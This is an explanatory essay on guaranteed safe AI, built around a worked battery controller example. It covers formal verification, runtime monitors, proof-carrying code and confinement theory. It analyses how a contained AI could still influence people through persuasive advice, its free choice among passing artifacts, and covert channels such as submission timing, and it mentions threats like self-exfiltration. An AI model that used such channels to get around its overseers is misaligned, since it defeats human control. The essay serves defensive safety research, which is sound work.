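# Restricting AI Outputs to Verified Artifacts That Machines Run, Instead of Advice That People Read

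## Why advice to people escapes a physical safety specification

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety that put a mathematical check between a powerful AI system and the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the family by three parts: a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a program that verifies the AI's behaviour against both. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has run a programme on the idea since mid-2024.

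This kind of check works on things that mathematics describes well, such as voltages or the position of a robot arm. But much of what AI systems produce is prose, which can do damage when somebody reads it, believes it and acts on it, and voltage limits don't prevent that. A drastic response is to forbid the prose and let the AI hand over only formal objects that machines check and run, so that nobody takes its advice. It is much less clear whether such a rule stops the AI from influencing people, since they still watch the machines and read the code.

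### A battery, a report and a controller

A company that runs a large battery on the electricity grid charges it when power is plentiful and discharges it when demand peaks. A person or a machine has to decide, minute by minute, how much to charge or discharge. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of the ARIA programme, Dalrymple (2024) listed this sort of work among the programme's candidate uses and noted that energy storage and renewable supply make it especially complex.

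The company asks an AI to manage the battery. The AI could write a twelve-page report on prices and cell wear, with a charging schedule, which the shift operators read before they decide what to do. This report is advice, meaning AI output intended for a person who then makes the decision. The AI could instead deliver a controller, a program that reads the battery's meters every minute and sets the power itself. The controller is an artifact, meaning a formal object that an AI produces and a machine can check and use. Mathematical proofs and ordinary programs are also artifacts.

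Before connecting the controller to the battery, the company needs a specification, a precise statement of what the artifact must or must not do. Suppose the battery can hold 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) and the engineers want to keep it from filling completely. They specify that the stored energy never exceeds 90 MWh. Because this specification describes the battery and the controller is only code, the engineers also need a world model, the mathematical description of the environment that their safety proof assumes. The model can be small here. Power flows at no more than 60 megawatts in either direction, so the stored energy changes by at most 1 MWh per minute, and it rises only while the battery charges.

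The AI now submits a controller that never charges during a minute that begins above 89 MWh. With it comes a certificate, data that lets a simple program confirm that the controller meets the specification. In this toy case the certificate is an argument with two branches:

- If a minute begins at 89 MWh or less, it ends at 90 or less, because the level can rise by only 1.
- If a minute begins between 89 and 90 MWh, the controller does not charge, so the level cannot rise.

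A battery that starts at or below 90 MWh therefore never goes above it. The checker, the small trusted program that accepts or rejects certificates, only has to test the two branches. How the AI found the controller doesn't matter. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise, and they estimate that a proof checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written code. A real battery also has heat, ageing and faulty sensors, so its certificate would be far longer, but the AI would still search for the controller and the checker would still test the certificate. The world model, specification and checker together are called a gatekeeper.

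### How a sentence gets past the check

The 90 MWh limit is a small physical containment specification. It restricts physical states and flows and does not cover what people come to know or believe. The same is true of a rule that no robot arm leaves its cage, and of some of the early applications that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, such as DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

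A report can pass the same check and still lead to harm. Suppose it contains the sentence "the temperature alarm on rack seven has given false readings since March, and staff may silence it". An operator silences the alarm, and three weeks later the rack overheats and burns. When the AI emitted the report, every quantity in the specification was within its limits, and emitting the report moved no energy. Or suppose the report persuades the manager to give the AI a login to the neighbouring substations. Then the battery may always stay under 90 MWh while the harm happens somewhere else. The AI need not intend any of this, because an honest mistake about the alarm would lead to the same fire.

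An obvious reply is that the engineers picked a silly specification and should have written "no harm to people" instead of a number of megawatt-hours. Dalrymple gives a formula of just that kind as an example. Slightly simplified, it reads:

P( for some person v: Harmed(v, W(AI, ω)) and not Harmed(v, W(nothing, ω)) ) < 1/10,000

Here ω stands for all the circumstances the engineers do not know, and W is the course of events the world model predicts, once with the AI's output in place and once with the AI doing nothing. In words, the chance that somebody comes to harm who would have been fine without the AI must be less than one in ten thousand.

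The specification therefore explicitly covers harm to people, but the formula is only as good as W. If W consists of equations for charge and power, the report changes none of its variables. For every ω, the predicted course of events is then the same with or without the report, so the calculated probability that the report harms someone is exactly zero and the report passes. This is arguably worse than having no specification for reports, because the company now holds a valid proof that its report is safe.

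### Modelling the reader or cutting the flow

The engineers can repair this either by adding the readers to the world model or by keeping the AI's information from reaching any readers.

Modelling the readers is the more ambitious of the two, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard. They consider a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on all sorts of facts about the world, so the world model would have to be very detailed. The engineers could instead forbid advice that the AI itself believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to find out what a black-box system believes. "Harm" is also vague in borderline cases. A measurable proxy, such as a panel's harmfulness rating, may track harm well in normal use but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises its advice to score well.

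According to the same paper, it is doubtful that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. The paper instead proposes a nondeterministic world model, which lists things a person might do without assigning them probabilities. The proof must then hold for every action on the list.

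This works for the controller because the level stays under 90 MWh whatever charging rate the operators request, as long as their requests pass through the controller. The engineers don't need to know anything about the operators. The same method fails for the report. If the list covers everything a reader could do, it includes silencing the alarm and handing out logins, so no report can ever pass. If the engineers remove the disastrous acts from the list, they assume what they wanted to prove. They would need a list that changes with the report's wording and captures which sentences could lead this particular operator to do what. Critics of guaranteed safe AI have asked its advocates to sketch how that would work, but no worked-out model of this kind seems to exist.

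Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* who now directs the ARIA programme, largely grants the point. Replying to critics, she has written that the approach is poorly suited to problems that depend on the actions of individual people in a way that something like the law of large numbers cannot smooth out. The oddities of single households average out in the evening demand of a million homes, but there is no such averaging when one operator reads one report. She also does not consider the approach promising for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety in it. She gives electrical grids and supply chains as examples of a good fit.

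In the same reply, Ammann says the approach is for AI systems more capable than those that would already help a rogue actor cause large-scale harm, but not so capable that they could discover and exploit new physics by thought alone. The dangers she names in that range include systems that copy themselves out of their servers, systems that do their own AI research, and systems that people can no longer safely interact with directly because they may be able to model human psychology and exploit it. The method is therefore meant partly for a threat that works through human psychology, even though it cannot model human psychology. This is consistent with her list of good fits only if the safety comes from not talking to the AI, or from talking to it through a very narrow channel.

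This is a reason to stop AI advice from reaching people, since engineers would then not need a theory of how readers respond to it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design close to this, in which an AI interacts only with a formal theorem-prover and can only add proven facts to a library. The paper claims that such an agent would have no actions that meaningfully influence the real world, and would never learn to communicate with people beyond formalising and reasoning about mathematics.

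The ARIA programme itself does not restrict AI outputs to artifacts that machines run. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, includes closed-loop systems in which a main controller runs alongside a runtime monitor (a program that watches it) and a simpler backup controller. It also includes what it calls certified decision-support, such as a planning tool whose recommendations carry checkable guarantees relative to a formal model. For the battery, that would be a charging schedule with a proof attached. The schedule is still advice if an operator reads it and decides whether to follow it. The proof covers the megawatt-hours in the schedule but not what the operator concludes from the covering note.

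### How far AI text moves people

This matters in practice because what an AI writes can influence people. The best current evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The team, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026.

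In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100. A web application then randomly assigned them to a text chat with an AI or a human persuader, and they rated the stance again afterwards. The chats ran for a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and the researchers counted only the shift beyond that group's as persuasion. The AI persuaders were six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by supplying information.

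The human persuaders were strong competition. They included roughly the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, fundraising canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, and the best performers could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
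|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from a comparison within a single experiment, so the rows add up to slightly different totals for the AI. During about eight hours of coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the individual human estimates was higher than the AI's.

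In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus, while the AI increased them by 21.3 points.

The most useful result for a rule about information flow is probably the test of a throttled AI. Without limits, the models wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay. When the researchers held them to roughly the debaters' pace, about 50 words every minute and a half, their lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Across human and AI conditions, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation closely predicted persuasion, and predicted it better than the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell when claims were false. Limiting the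 text therefore reduced the AI's influence, but the throttled AI still persuaded people as much as the coached debaters, who were the best human persuaders in the study.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters a good deal for elections but less for the battery, where an operator may silence the alarm the same afternoon.

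None of this shows a misaligned AI harming anyone. The researchers told the models to persuade, and they did not measure harm. The idea of an AI persuading its human auditors appears only as a worry in the paper's introduction. The participants were also paid volunteers discussing public policy with a stranger, whereas a grid operator has training and instruments. Knowledge helped a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The participants did not know whether they were talking to a machine, and an operator would know. However, earlier work cited in the paper found that labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. The study does establish that current systems, when asked, can change what people think and do through text alone, an ability that a physical containment specification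 does not account for.

### The machine-only restriction

The machine-only restriction would cut the flow by allowing an AI to emit only artifacts that pass a formal check and that machines run. For the battery, the AI submits its controller and certificate to the checker. If the checker accepts them, the battery's computer runs the controller under a runtime monitor. Otherwise, the computer discards the submission. The AI provides no report or covering note and answers no questions about why it chose its charging schedule.

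The operator can no longer read the sentence about rack seven. But the operators still see the battery charge at four in the morning and draw conclusions from it. An engineer will open the controller's code after the first fault, and another team may copy parts of it for a different battery. Each time, people learn something from an object the AI chose, quite possibly from many that would have passed the same check. A channel is any path by which the AI's choices can change what people know or believe. Does the machine-only restriction close the channel, or only narrow it?

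## How verified artifacts are produced, checked and run

Whether the machine-only restriction closes the channel depends on who handles an artifact after an AI writes it and before a machine runs it. Version 1 of the ARIA programme thesis, which Dalrymple published in February 2024, is probably the fullest plan for getting an artifact from the AI to the machine. ARIA (2025) has since moved the programme's effort from specialised AI systems to the tools those systems would use, and now considers a timely international consensus on the plan less likely, but the steps work the same way without one.

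### From world model to running controller

The work starts with the world model. Every later proof depends on it, so Dalrymple wants teams of people to audit it, in a modelling language they can read. An AI system helps draft the model. It might extract a cable's capacity from an engineering drawing, or turn a published paper into equations. It submits each piece as a patch, a small proposed edit, and people review every patch.

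The specification goes through the same review, but it starts as a discussion among the people affected about which risks they will accept. A second AI model talks through the risks and benefits with them and drafts a quantitative requirement from the outcome.

A training loop then turns a powerful AI model into a neural network with a single job, such as running the battery. The loop is similar to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and it favours networks whose properties are easy to prove. If the verifier finds a situation in which the network would break the specification, the loop uses that situation as another training example.

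Another AI model then searches for a certificate, and the checker tests it. If the proof fails, the checker returns a counterexample or an error message and the AI tries again. If it succeeds, stakeholders review the proven risk and decide whether to deploy the controller. While the controller runs, other software compares incoming data with the world model to detect when the real environment departs from it.

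The certificate has to establish this condition:

for every C in I: P( trajectory is unsafe | system runs in C ) ≤ p%

Here C is one set of starting conditions, I is the family of all starting conditions the engineers consider plausible, and a trajectory is the course of events that follows. Whichever plausible conditions the system starts from, the chance of an unsafe trajectory must be at most p percent. The family can be infinite, and for the battery it could contain every starting charge between 10 and 90 percent of capacity.

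Dalrymple contrasts this with ordinary AI evaluations, where testers try a finite list of prompts and estimate how often the answers are unsafe. If one prompt in a thousand fails every time, the estimated failure rate is only 0.1 percent, even though every user who enters that prompt will get an unsafe answer. The evaluation also doesn't cover prompts that aren't on the list.

### Two tiers of AI models

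The AI models in this workflow don't all have to be equally capable. Dalrymple's diagram uses two labels for their scale, "limited to roughly human-level" and "potentially strongly superhuman". The first appears to apply to the models that talk with people and write patches for the world model and specification, and the second to those used for proof search and controller training. This reading fits the text of the thesis, which describes the modelling assistants as human-level or near-human-level and leaves the hard search for proofs to "black-box advanced AI systems".

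Dalrymple gave the reason in a later podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*. Like Ammann, he has in mind systems that people can't safely talk to, and he thinks they might also release unstoppable malware if anyone connected them to the internet. He would keep such a system on a contained computer and have it develop special-purpose agents, such as one that uses weather and demand forecasts to decide when to charge and discharge batteries. To help people write specifications, he would use systems about as capable as those available at the time of the interview, or at least ones that pose no catastrophic risk.

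If engineers keep the two tiers separate, no one reads a sentence written by the strongest models. The weaker tier still gives advice, though, and "roughly human-level" is a loose limit on it. A model can be about as good as a human engineer at describing a power grid but much better at changing people's minds. The models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested already out-persuaded coached debaters. The split therefore reduces the danger of a superhuman system talking to people more than the danger of an ordinary assistant persuading an engineer to accept a bad world model, which depends on how well people review the patches.

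### The battery, worked through

The earlier battery had a limit only at the top. Suppose the engineers now want its charge to stay between 10 and 90 percent of capacity. Write x for the charge as a fraction of capacity, so the specification is 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.9. Their world model moves in steps of two hours:

x' = x + u + d, with |d| ≤ 0.05

Here x' is the charge at the end of the step, and u is the change in charge that the controller commands, which is negative when the battery discharges. The disturbance d is any other change in charge, such as from losses or late changes in demand. The engineers assume that d never exceeds 5 percent of capacity in one step.

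The AI submits a very simple controller:

u = −k(x − 0.5)

The controller pushes the charge back towards half full, with a strength set by the gain, k. With k = 0.5 and a charge of 0.9, it commands a discharge of 0.2. The checker has to determine which values of k are safe.

It helps to measure the distance from half full, y = x − 0.5. The safe range is then |y| ≤ 0.4, and putting the controller into the world model gives

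y' = (1 − k)y + d

From inside the safe range, the worst case starts at the edge, where |y| = 0.4, with the largest disturbance pushing the same way as the first term. The battery then ends up 0.4|1 − k| + 0.05 away from half full. The controller preserves the safe range exactly when this is no more than 0.4:

0.4|1 − k| + 0.05 ≤ 0.4

|1 − k| ≤ 0.875

0.125 ≤ k ≤ 1.875

If k lies in this interval, every step that begins in the safe range also ends there, so the next step begins there too, and the argument repeats forever. If k lies outside it, a single bad step can break the specification:

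- With k = 0.05, the controller is too timid. At a charge of 0.9 it takes out only 0.02, the disturbance adds 0.05, and the battery ends at 0.93.
- With k = 1.9, it overreacts. At 0.9 it takes out 0.76, which leaves 0.14, and the disturbance drags the battery down to 0.09.

Starting at half charge doesn't rescue either controller, since a run of bad disturbances would eventually carry the battery out of the range anyway.

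The certificate here is little more than the inequality, which the checker can confirm with a few lines of arithmetic. The result is stronger than Dalrymple's condition requires, because within the model the chance of leaving the range is zero. But the engineers may believe only that the chance of a disturbance above their limit on d is at most one in a million per step. A year has 4,380 two-hour steps, so the chance that the charge leaves the range during a year would then be at most 4,380 in a million, or about 0.44 percent, whatever the starting charge, which meets the probabilistic condition with p = 0.44.

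The checker accepts both k = 0.2 and k = 1.8, although the battery behaves very differently under each. With k = 1.8 and no disturbance, a battery at 0.9 drops to 0.18 in one step and climbs back to about 0.76 in the next, which would probably wear out the cells. The specification has no requirement about wear. The checker accepts any gain in the interval, so the AI decides which one the company gets, and that choice can carry information.

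### Running a stranger's code

Computer scientists worked on a similar problem in the 1990s, without AI. The kernel, the core of an operating system, sometimes has to run a program from an untrusted source, and a bad program inside the kernel can overwrite anything. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the program's author attach a formal proof that the program is safe. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) developed more of the underlying theory and applied the method to a second kind of program.

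The kernel's designer first publishes a safety policy. In a small example from Necula and Lee, the kernel keeps a table with a tag and a piece of data for each user process. A program that a user installs may read both of its own entries, but it may overwrite the data only if the tag is not zero. It may not access other processes' entries.

The author writes the program and attaches a proof. The kernel works out what the proof must show by going through the program backwards from its last instruction. For each instruction that reads memory, it adds a requirement that the address is readable, and for each one that writes memory, a requirement that the address is writable. If the program first tests whether the tag is zero, the requirement for writing applies only on the path where the tag is nonzero. The kernel then checks that the attached proof establishes these requirements. Because the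 kernel derives them from the code, an author can't substitute a valid proof about some other program.

Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic an application receives. Checking a filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, after which the filter ran at full speed with no further safety checks. According to Necula, the filters were ten times faster than equivalent ones written in the usual interpreted language.

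If somebody tampers with the program or its proof, the check usually fails. Necula points out that in the few cases where it still passes, the altered program is also safe. So the kernel doesn't need a signature or evidence that the author is trustworthy. This carries over to AI, because the checker rejects exactly the controllers whose proofs fail, whether the AI is honest but mistaken or trying to sabotage the battery.

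But "safe" means only that the program obeys the policy. If an attacker swaps one passing filter for another, the new filter still obeys the memory rules, even if it picks out different traffic. Necula and Lee also left timing out of their formal model of the processor because it doesn't affect memory safety. Their policy therefore treats two filters that respond at different speeds as equally acceptable, though an observer could tell them apart by timing them. That hardly matters if the aim is only to protect the kernel's memory, but it matters a lot if the aim is to keep the program's author from communicating.

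The method's main weakness was that proofs were hard to produce. The filters contained no loops, and Necula doubted that proving programs one by one would scale to realistic sizes. He thought compilers that produce a proof as they translate a program were more promising. Under the newer proposals, AI would produce the proofs instead. These proposals also extend the method from programs to physical systems, where a proof can be valid even though the world model it relies on is wrong.

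### When the proof's assumptions stop holding

The proof for the battery holds only as long as |d| ≤ 0.05. A second problem is that realistic controllers may be large neural networks with many inputs. Dalrymple notes in the Future of Life Institute interview that the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of variables, so nobody could show in advance that such a controller never gives a bad order. Engineers can respond to both problems by checking the controller's orders and the world model during operation.

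A simplex architecture checks the orders. An advanced controller does the work, a simpler backup controller stands by, and a decision module switches between them. In the traditional version, engineers have to prove beforehand that the backup is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed that requirement ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, machines under computer control). Their black-box version goes through the same routine at every step:

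1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that starts with this command and ends somewhere safe, such as a parked car or aircraft flying in separate circles.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. It accepts the plan only if the system stays safe throughout and would remain safe if it repeated the last command forever.
4. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan fails, or the simulation takes too long, the module carries on with the plan it stored earlier.

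The safety proof is a short induction. The system starts with a safe plan, and the module only replaces a safe plan with another safe one, so the system always has a safe plan to follow. The proof doesn't require either controller to be correct. A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues also proved that the module never overrides the advanced controller if that controller always leaves a way back to safety and the other two parts work perfectly.

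Tests of the design used simulated F-16 fighter jets flying towards each other from the edge of a circle, with neural networks as the backup controller. The networks come from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. With three aircraft and no decision module, two of the jets passed 175 feet apart, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With a module that enforced a 1,500-foot separation, the closest pass was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for fifteen. The fifteen jets flew something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed, and anyone who watched the simulation could learn the manoeuvre from it.

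These were simulations, and the guarantee assumes an accurate model of the aircraft. The design would also need changes to work for the battery. A stored list of charging orders isn't adjusted to meter readings, so disturbances of 0.05 at each step can add up. Uncorrected, a battery that starts at half charge could reach 0.9 after eight steps and exceed it on the ninth.

The battery therefore needs a backup that reads the meter, and the earlier controller with k = 1 works. It orders the change that would return the charge to exactly 0.5. The decision module accepts the main controller's order if x + u is between 0.15 and 0.85, because then no disturbance within the assumed limit can push the charge out of range. If the charge is 0.80 and the main controller orders another 0.08, the total would be 0.88, so the module rejects the order and the backup orders a discharge of 0.30 instead. The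 main controller can be any neural network, even one that nobody understands.

The runtime monitor checks the world model. After each step it calculates what the disturbance must have been, d = x' − x − u. If the result is 0.08, above the assumed limit of 0.05, the world model is wrong, the proof no longer covers the main controller, and the monitor switches to the backup. This helps only if the backup can handle larger disturbances than the main controller. Here it can, because with k = 1 the equation above becomes y' = d, so the charge stays in the safe range for any disturbance up to 0.4, eight times the assumed limit. However, a battery that returns to half charge every two hours earns very little. In a revision of the thesis later in 2024, Dalrymple asked for this kind of backup, one that performs worse but satisfies the specification in a wider variety of situations.

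The monitor reacts only after the first disturbance that is larger than assumed. If the main controller aimed for a charge of 0.85 and the disturbance was 0.08, the battery is already at 0.93 when the monitor detects it. The backup can lower the charge in the next step, but until then the battery violates the specification. Engineers who can't accept that would have to assume larger disturbances from the start and restrict the main controller more tightly.

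### Having an AI export what it knows

Version 1 of the ARIA thesis proposes deploying a neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, mostly avoid this because they consider the inner workings of such networks too messy to verify easily. They want an AI to discover an algorithm and then write it as ordinary code with a proof attached. A DNA synthesiser, a drone or an AI chip would itself check the proof, and would run only code proven to meet the device's specification.

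People would still write the specifications, with AI helping to make sure that nothing important is missing, and AI would write the code and proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro base their case on two facts: even a superintelligent system cannot prove something false, and checking a proof takes little computation. That seems right, but the approach then depends entirely on the specification, and some that they mention are very ambitious, such as that an AI never lies. Stating that requirement formally is a different kind of task from listing which memory addresses a program may read. They also suggest that media should counter large numbers of persuasive bots by requiring proof that a poster is human. This could keep bots off a forum, but it wouldn't protect a battery operator who knowingly reads a report by an AI.

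In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark called the method vericoding. A person writes the specification, an AI writes the code and the proof, and a checker confirms the result. He reported that AI systems succeeded on 27 percent of such tasks in Lean, 44 percent in Rust and 82 percent in Dafny, three programming languages with tools for verification. On the easier task of proving that existing code meets its specification, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year, and he expected all these numbers to improve quickly. A failed attempt does little damage, because the checker rejects it and the AI can try again. But the figures count programs that meet a given specification, so a program can count as a success even if the person specified the wrong thing.

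Exporting what a system knows as code is the more doubtful step. Tegmark observes that cats can't code, while people can write a modest fraction of what they know as a program. He conjectures that this fraction keeps growing with intelligence, so a system close to superintelligence could turn much of its knowledge into verified code. Tegmark says that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to code it up and then verify the code, rather than put him in the cockpit.

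The talk does not test this conjecture. If it is false, the verified code will often perform worse than the network it came from, and companies will be tempted to run the network instead.

Successful export has a mixed effect on the information channel. Ordinary code is much easier to read than the millions of numbers inside a neural network, which helps engineers find faults but also makes the artifact a better way to convey information to people. Tegmark points out that nobody has to read the code to trust it, but people may still read parts of it out of curiosity.

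### Who reads what

None of these designs needs a person to read a proof. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Dalrymple says that people should instead audit whether the AI has proved the right theorem. The software that he planned for version 1 also includes an interface where people review sample trajectories, which are examples of how the controller would behave. While people build the world model, they read no prose written by the strongest models, but from the decision to deploy onwards, they look at behaviour that those models shaped.

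The table follows the battery's controller through version 1. Its last entry assumes that engineers do what engineers usually do after a fault.

| Stage | What machines read | What people read |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Measurements, drawings, scientific papers | Every proposed patch, and what the roughly human-level assistant writes about it |
| Specification | Statements from the people affected | Draft requirements, and the assistant's account of risks and benefits |
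| Controller training | Situations in which the controller failed | Nothing, as long as training works |
| Proof search | World model, specification, controller | Nothing |
| Checking | The certificate | Whether it passed |
| Decision to deploy | Nothing new | The proven risk, and sample trajectories of the controller |
| Operation | Meter readings and proposed orders | When and how much the battery charges |
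| Monitoring | The gap between predicted and measured charge | Alerts, and after a fault probably the controller's code |

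## What the AI can choose and what people learn

An operator who can tell whether the AI submitted a gain of 0.2 or 1.8 has received information from the AI, even if it is only the answer to a yes-or-no question. The AI is free to choose among all the artifacts that would pass the check. People who worry about an AI's information channel to the outside world may mean this free choice, or they may mean disclosure, which is what people learn from an artifact or its behaviour, whether or not the AI intended it.

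Engineers can put a number on free choice. To convey different messages, the AI needs outcomes that people can tell apart. If N distinguishable artifacts pass the check, the AI can submit any one of them or submit nothing, which makes N + 1 outcomes. (The computer discards submissions that fail, so from outside they look the same as a refusal.) A bit is a choice between two options, and b bits distinguish 2^b options, so one submission conveys at most

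log2(N + 1) bits

Seven acceptable artifacts plus the option to refuse would give eight outcomes, or 3 bits. If the AI cannot refuse, the limit drops to log2 N, where N is the number of acceptable artifacts. Disclosure has no such formula, because it depends on who is looking and what they already knew.

The AI's freedom to choose and the amount people learn are separate quantities, and either can be large while the other is zero. Suppose the company wants a program that sorts meter readings by time. An enormous number of programs do this, all returning the same list, so people learn nothing from which one the AI picks as long as nobody opens the program or times it. Now suppose the company gives the AI last year's hourly prices and asks for the most profitable charging schedule. If exactly one schedule earns the maximum and the AI has to submit something, its free choice is log2 1 = 0 bits,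 but a trader who reads the schedule may still learn a lot about running a battery.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Even if the program can't touch any of the customer's other files, it may send its owner the data it was given. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem.

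Lampson sorted the leaks into three groups. A program can write to storage that someone else later reads. It can use a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services, by hiding information in the amount. Or it can use a covert channel, one that nobody meant to carry information, such as by working the computer so hard that other programs slow down. Lampson thought that a strict format for bills would cut that leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take much more.

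Under the machine-only restriction, the artifact corresponds to the bill. It has to leave the AI's computer because the company wants it. Its departure time is a covert channel. If people can see the minute of the day when the AI submitted its controller, the AI can choose among 1,440 times, which adds about 10.5 bits. The company can remove those bits by holding every submission until midnight.

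Lampson's general remedy was to let the customer determine in advance everything that the program feeds into such channels. That works for a bill, since a customer can compute the price from published rates. It defeats the purpose for a controller, because a company that could determine the controller in advance wouldn't need the AI. According to Purdue University's lecture slides, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that legitimate channels are easy to close, while closing covert ones slows the system unreasonably. For AI artifacts, the reverse seems nearly true, because delaying them until midnight to close a covert channel does little harm, while closing the legitimate channel would block the useful work.

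Lampson also mentioned a cheaper alternative for customers who can live with some leakage, which is to limit how much a channel can carry.

### A closed channel

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published a definition of noninterference, which gives "closed" an exact meaning. According to SRI, the research institute whose computer science laboratory developed the theory, one party is noninterfering with another if nothing it does can influence what the other sees afterwards.

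The formal test, which Purdue University's *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* sets out for students, works by deletion. Take any sequence of commands to the system, w. Delete every command that came from the AI, and compare what people see in the two cases:

what people see after w = what people see after w without the AI's commands

If this holds for every possible w, the channel is closed. The test assumes that the system contains nothing sensitive at the start. A controller that the AI supplied last year would break this assumption, because deleting this year's commands leaves that controller running.

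For the battery, deletion means no new controller arrives and the backup keeps running. If the operators can notice the difference, in the charging pattern or in the company's earnings, the AI interferes with them. A useful controller has to make such a difference. So the machine-only restriction can't close the channel in Goguen and Meseguer's sense for any artifact whose effects people see.

Engineers could settle for a weaker requirement, that people see the same thing whichever passing artifact the AI submits. The sorting program meets it, except that the AI can still refuse. But the gatekeeper can't establish even this by examining artifacts one at a time. The introductory text *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* contrasts safety properties, which rule out particular bad behaviours, with security properties, which can't be captured just by ruling out behaviours. A controller gain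 of 0.2 breaks no rule, but it carries information because the AI could have submitted 1.8 instead. The submitted controller doesn't show that alternative, so somebody has to work out from the specification what else would have passed.

Free choice is therefore about cause and effect, but people can also learn things that no choice by the AI caused. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* makes a related distinction between information flow, where causes matter, and mere information sharing. If an operator and an AI read the same weather forecast, the operator can predict some of what the AI will do because they share information, even though none has flowed from the AI to the operator.

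### A narrowed channel

Strict noninterference is also too strong a requirement for much ordinary software. An election system has to publish a tally that depends on secret votes, and a password checker has to reject wrong passwords, which reveals a little about the right one. Smith (2009) gave these examples in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* and proposed a way to measure how much such programs leak.

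In his set-up, a program receives a secret and produces an output. An observer sees the output and gets one guess at the secret. Suppose there are 65,536 equally likely secrets (16 bits). Without the output, the observer has a 1 in 65,536 chance of guessing right. If the program always gives the same output for the same secret, and has 32 possible outputs, the average chance rises to 32 in 65,536. The chance is multiplied by the number of possible outputs, and the leak is the base-2 logarithm of that number, here 5 bits. A program with only one possible output leaks log2 1 = 0 bits, which is noninterference.

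When this is applied to an AI, the secret is whatever the AI might want to convey and the possible outputs are the N artifacts plus refusal, which gives the formula above, log2(N + 1). Smith also proved that, for programs without randomness, his measure equals the channel's classical capacity, which is the most information a sender can convey per use.

Smith showed that the average number of bits an output reveals, which is how most of the field measured leaks when he wrote, can be badly misleading. For example, a program that prints a 16-bit secret if the secret is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1, reveals only about 2.2 bits on average, yet one time in eight the observer learns the entire secret. A program that always prints the secret's last three bits reveals 3 bits on average, but its observer guesses the whole secret correctly only once in 8,192 tries. Smith's measure gives 13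 bits for the first program and 3 for the second. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that averages suit a channel that people use many times, and not an observer who sees one output or a few. A company that installs one controller a year sees only a few outputs, so averages don't suit its case.

The limit also applies to guesses about anything that depends on the secret, not just guesses at the whole secret. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, measured the largest factor by which an output can improve such a guess. With eight possible outcomes, this factor is at most eight. If an operator had a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing some fact that only the AI knew, one submission could raise that chance to at most eight in a thousand, averaged over the outcomes.

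### The battery in bits

The checker accepts any gain from 0.125 to 1.875, but a computer stores only finitely many values. Suppose the company allows the 65,536 values that 16 bits can represent, spread evenly from 0 up to just under 2. The step between neighbouring values is then 1/32,768. The smallest acceptable gain is step number 4,096 and the largest is step number 61,440, so the number of acceptable gains is

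61,440 − 4,096 + 1 = 57,345

and log2(57,345 + 1) is about 15.8 bits.

Without a safety check, the AI could have picked any of the 65,536 values, which is 16 bits of free choice. The specification excluded every unsafe gain but reduced that choice by only about a fifth of a bit. Bits are logarithmic, so a rule that rejects half of all artifacts removes one bit, and a rule that rejects 999 in every thousand removes about ten. Engineers who want a narrow channel can't expect a safety check alone to produce one.

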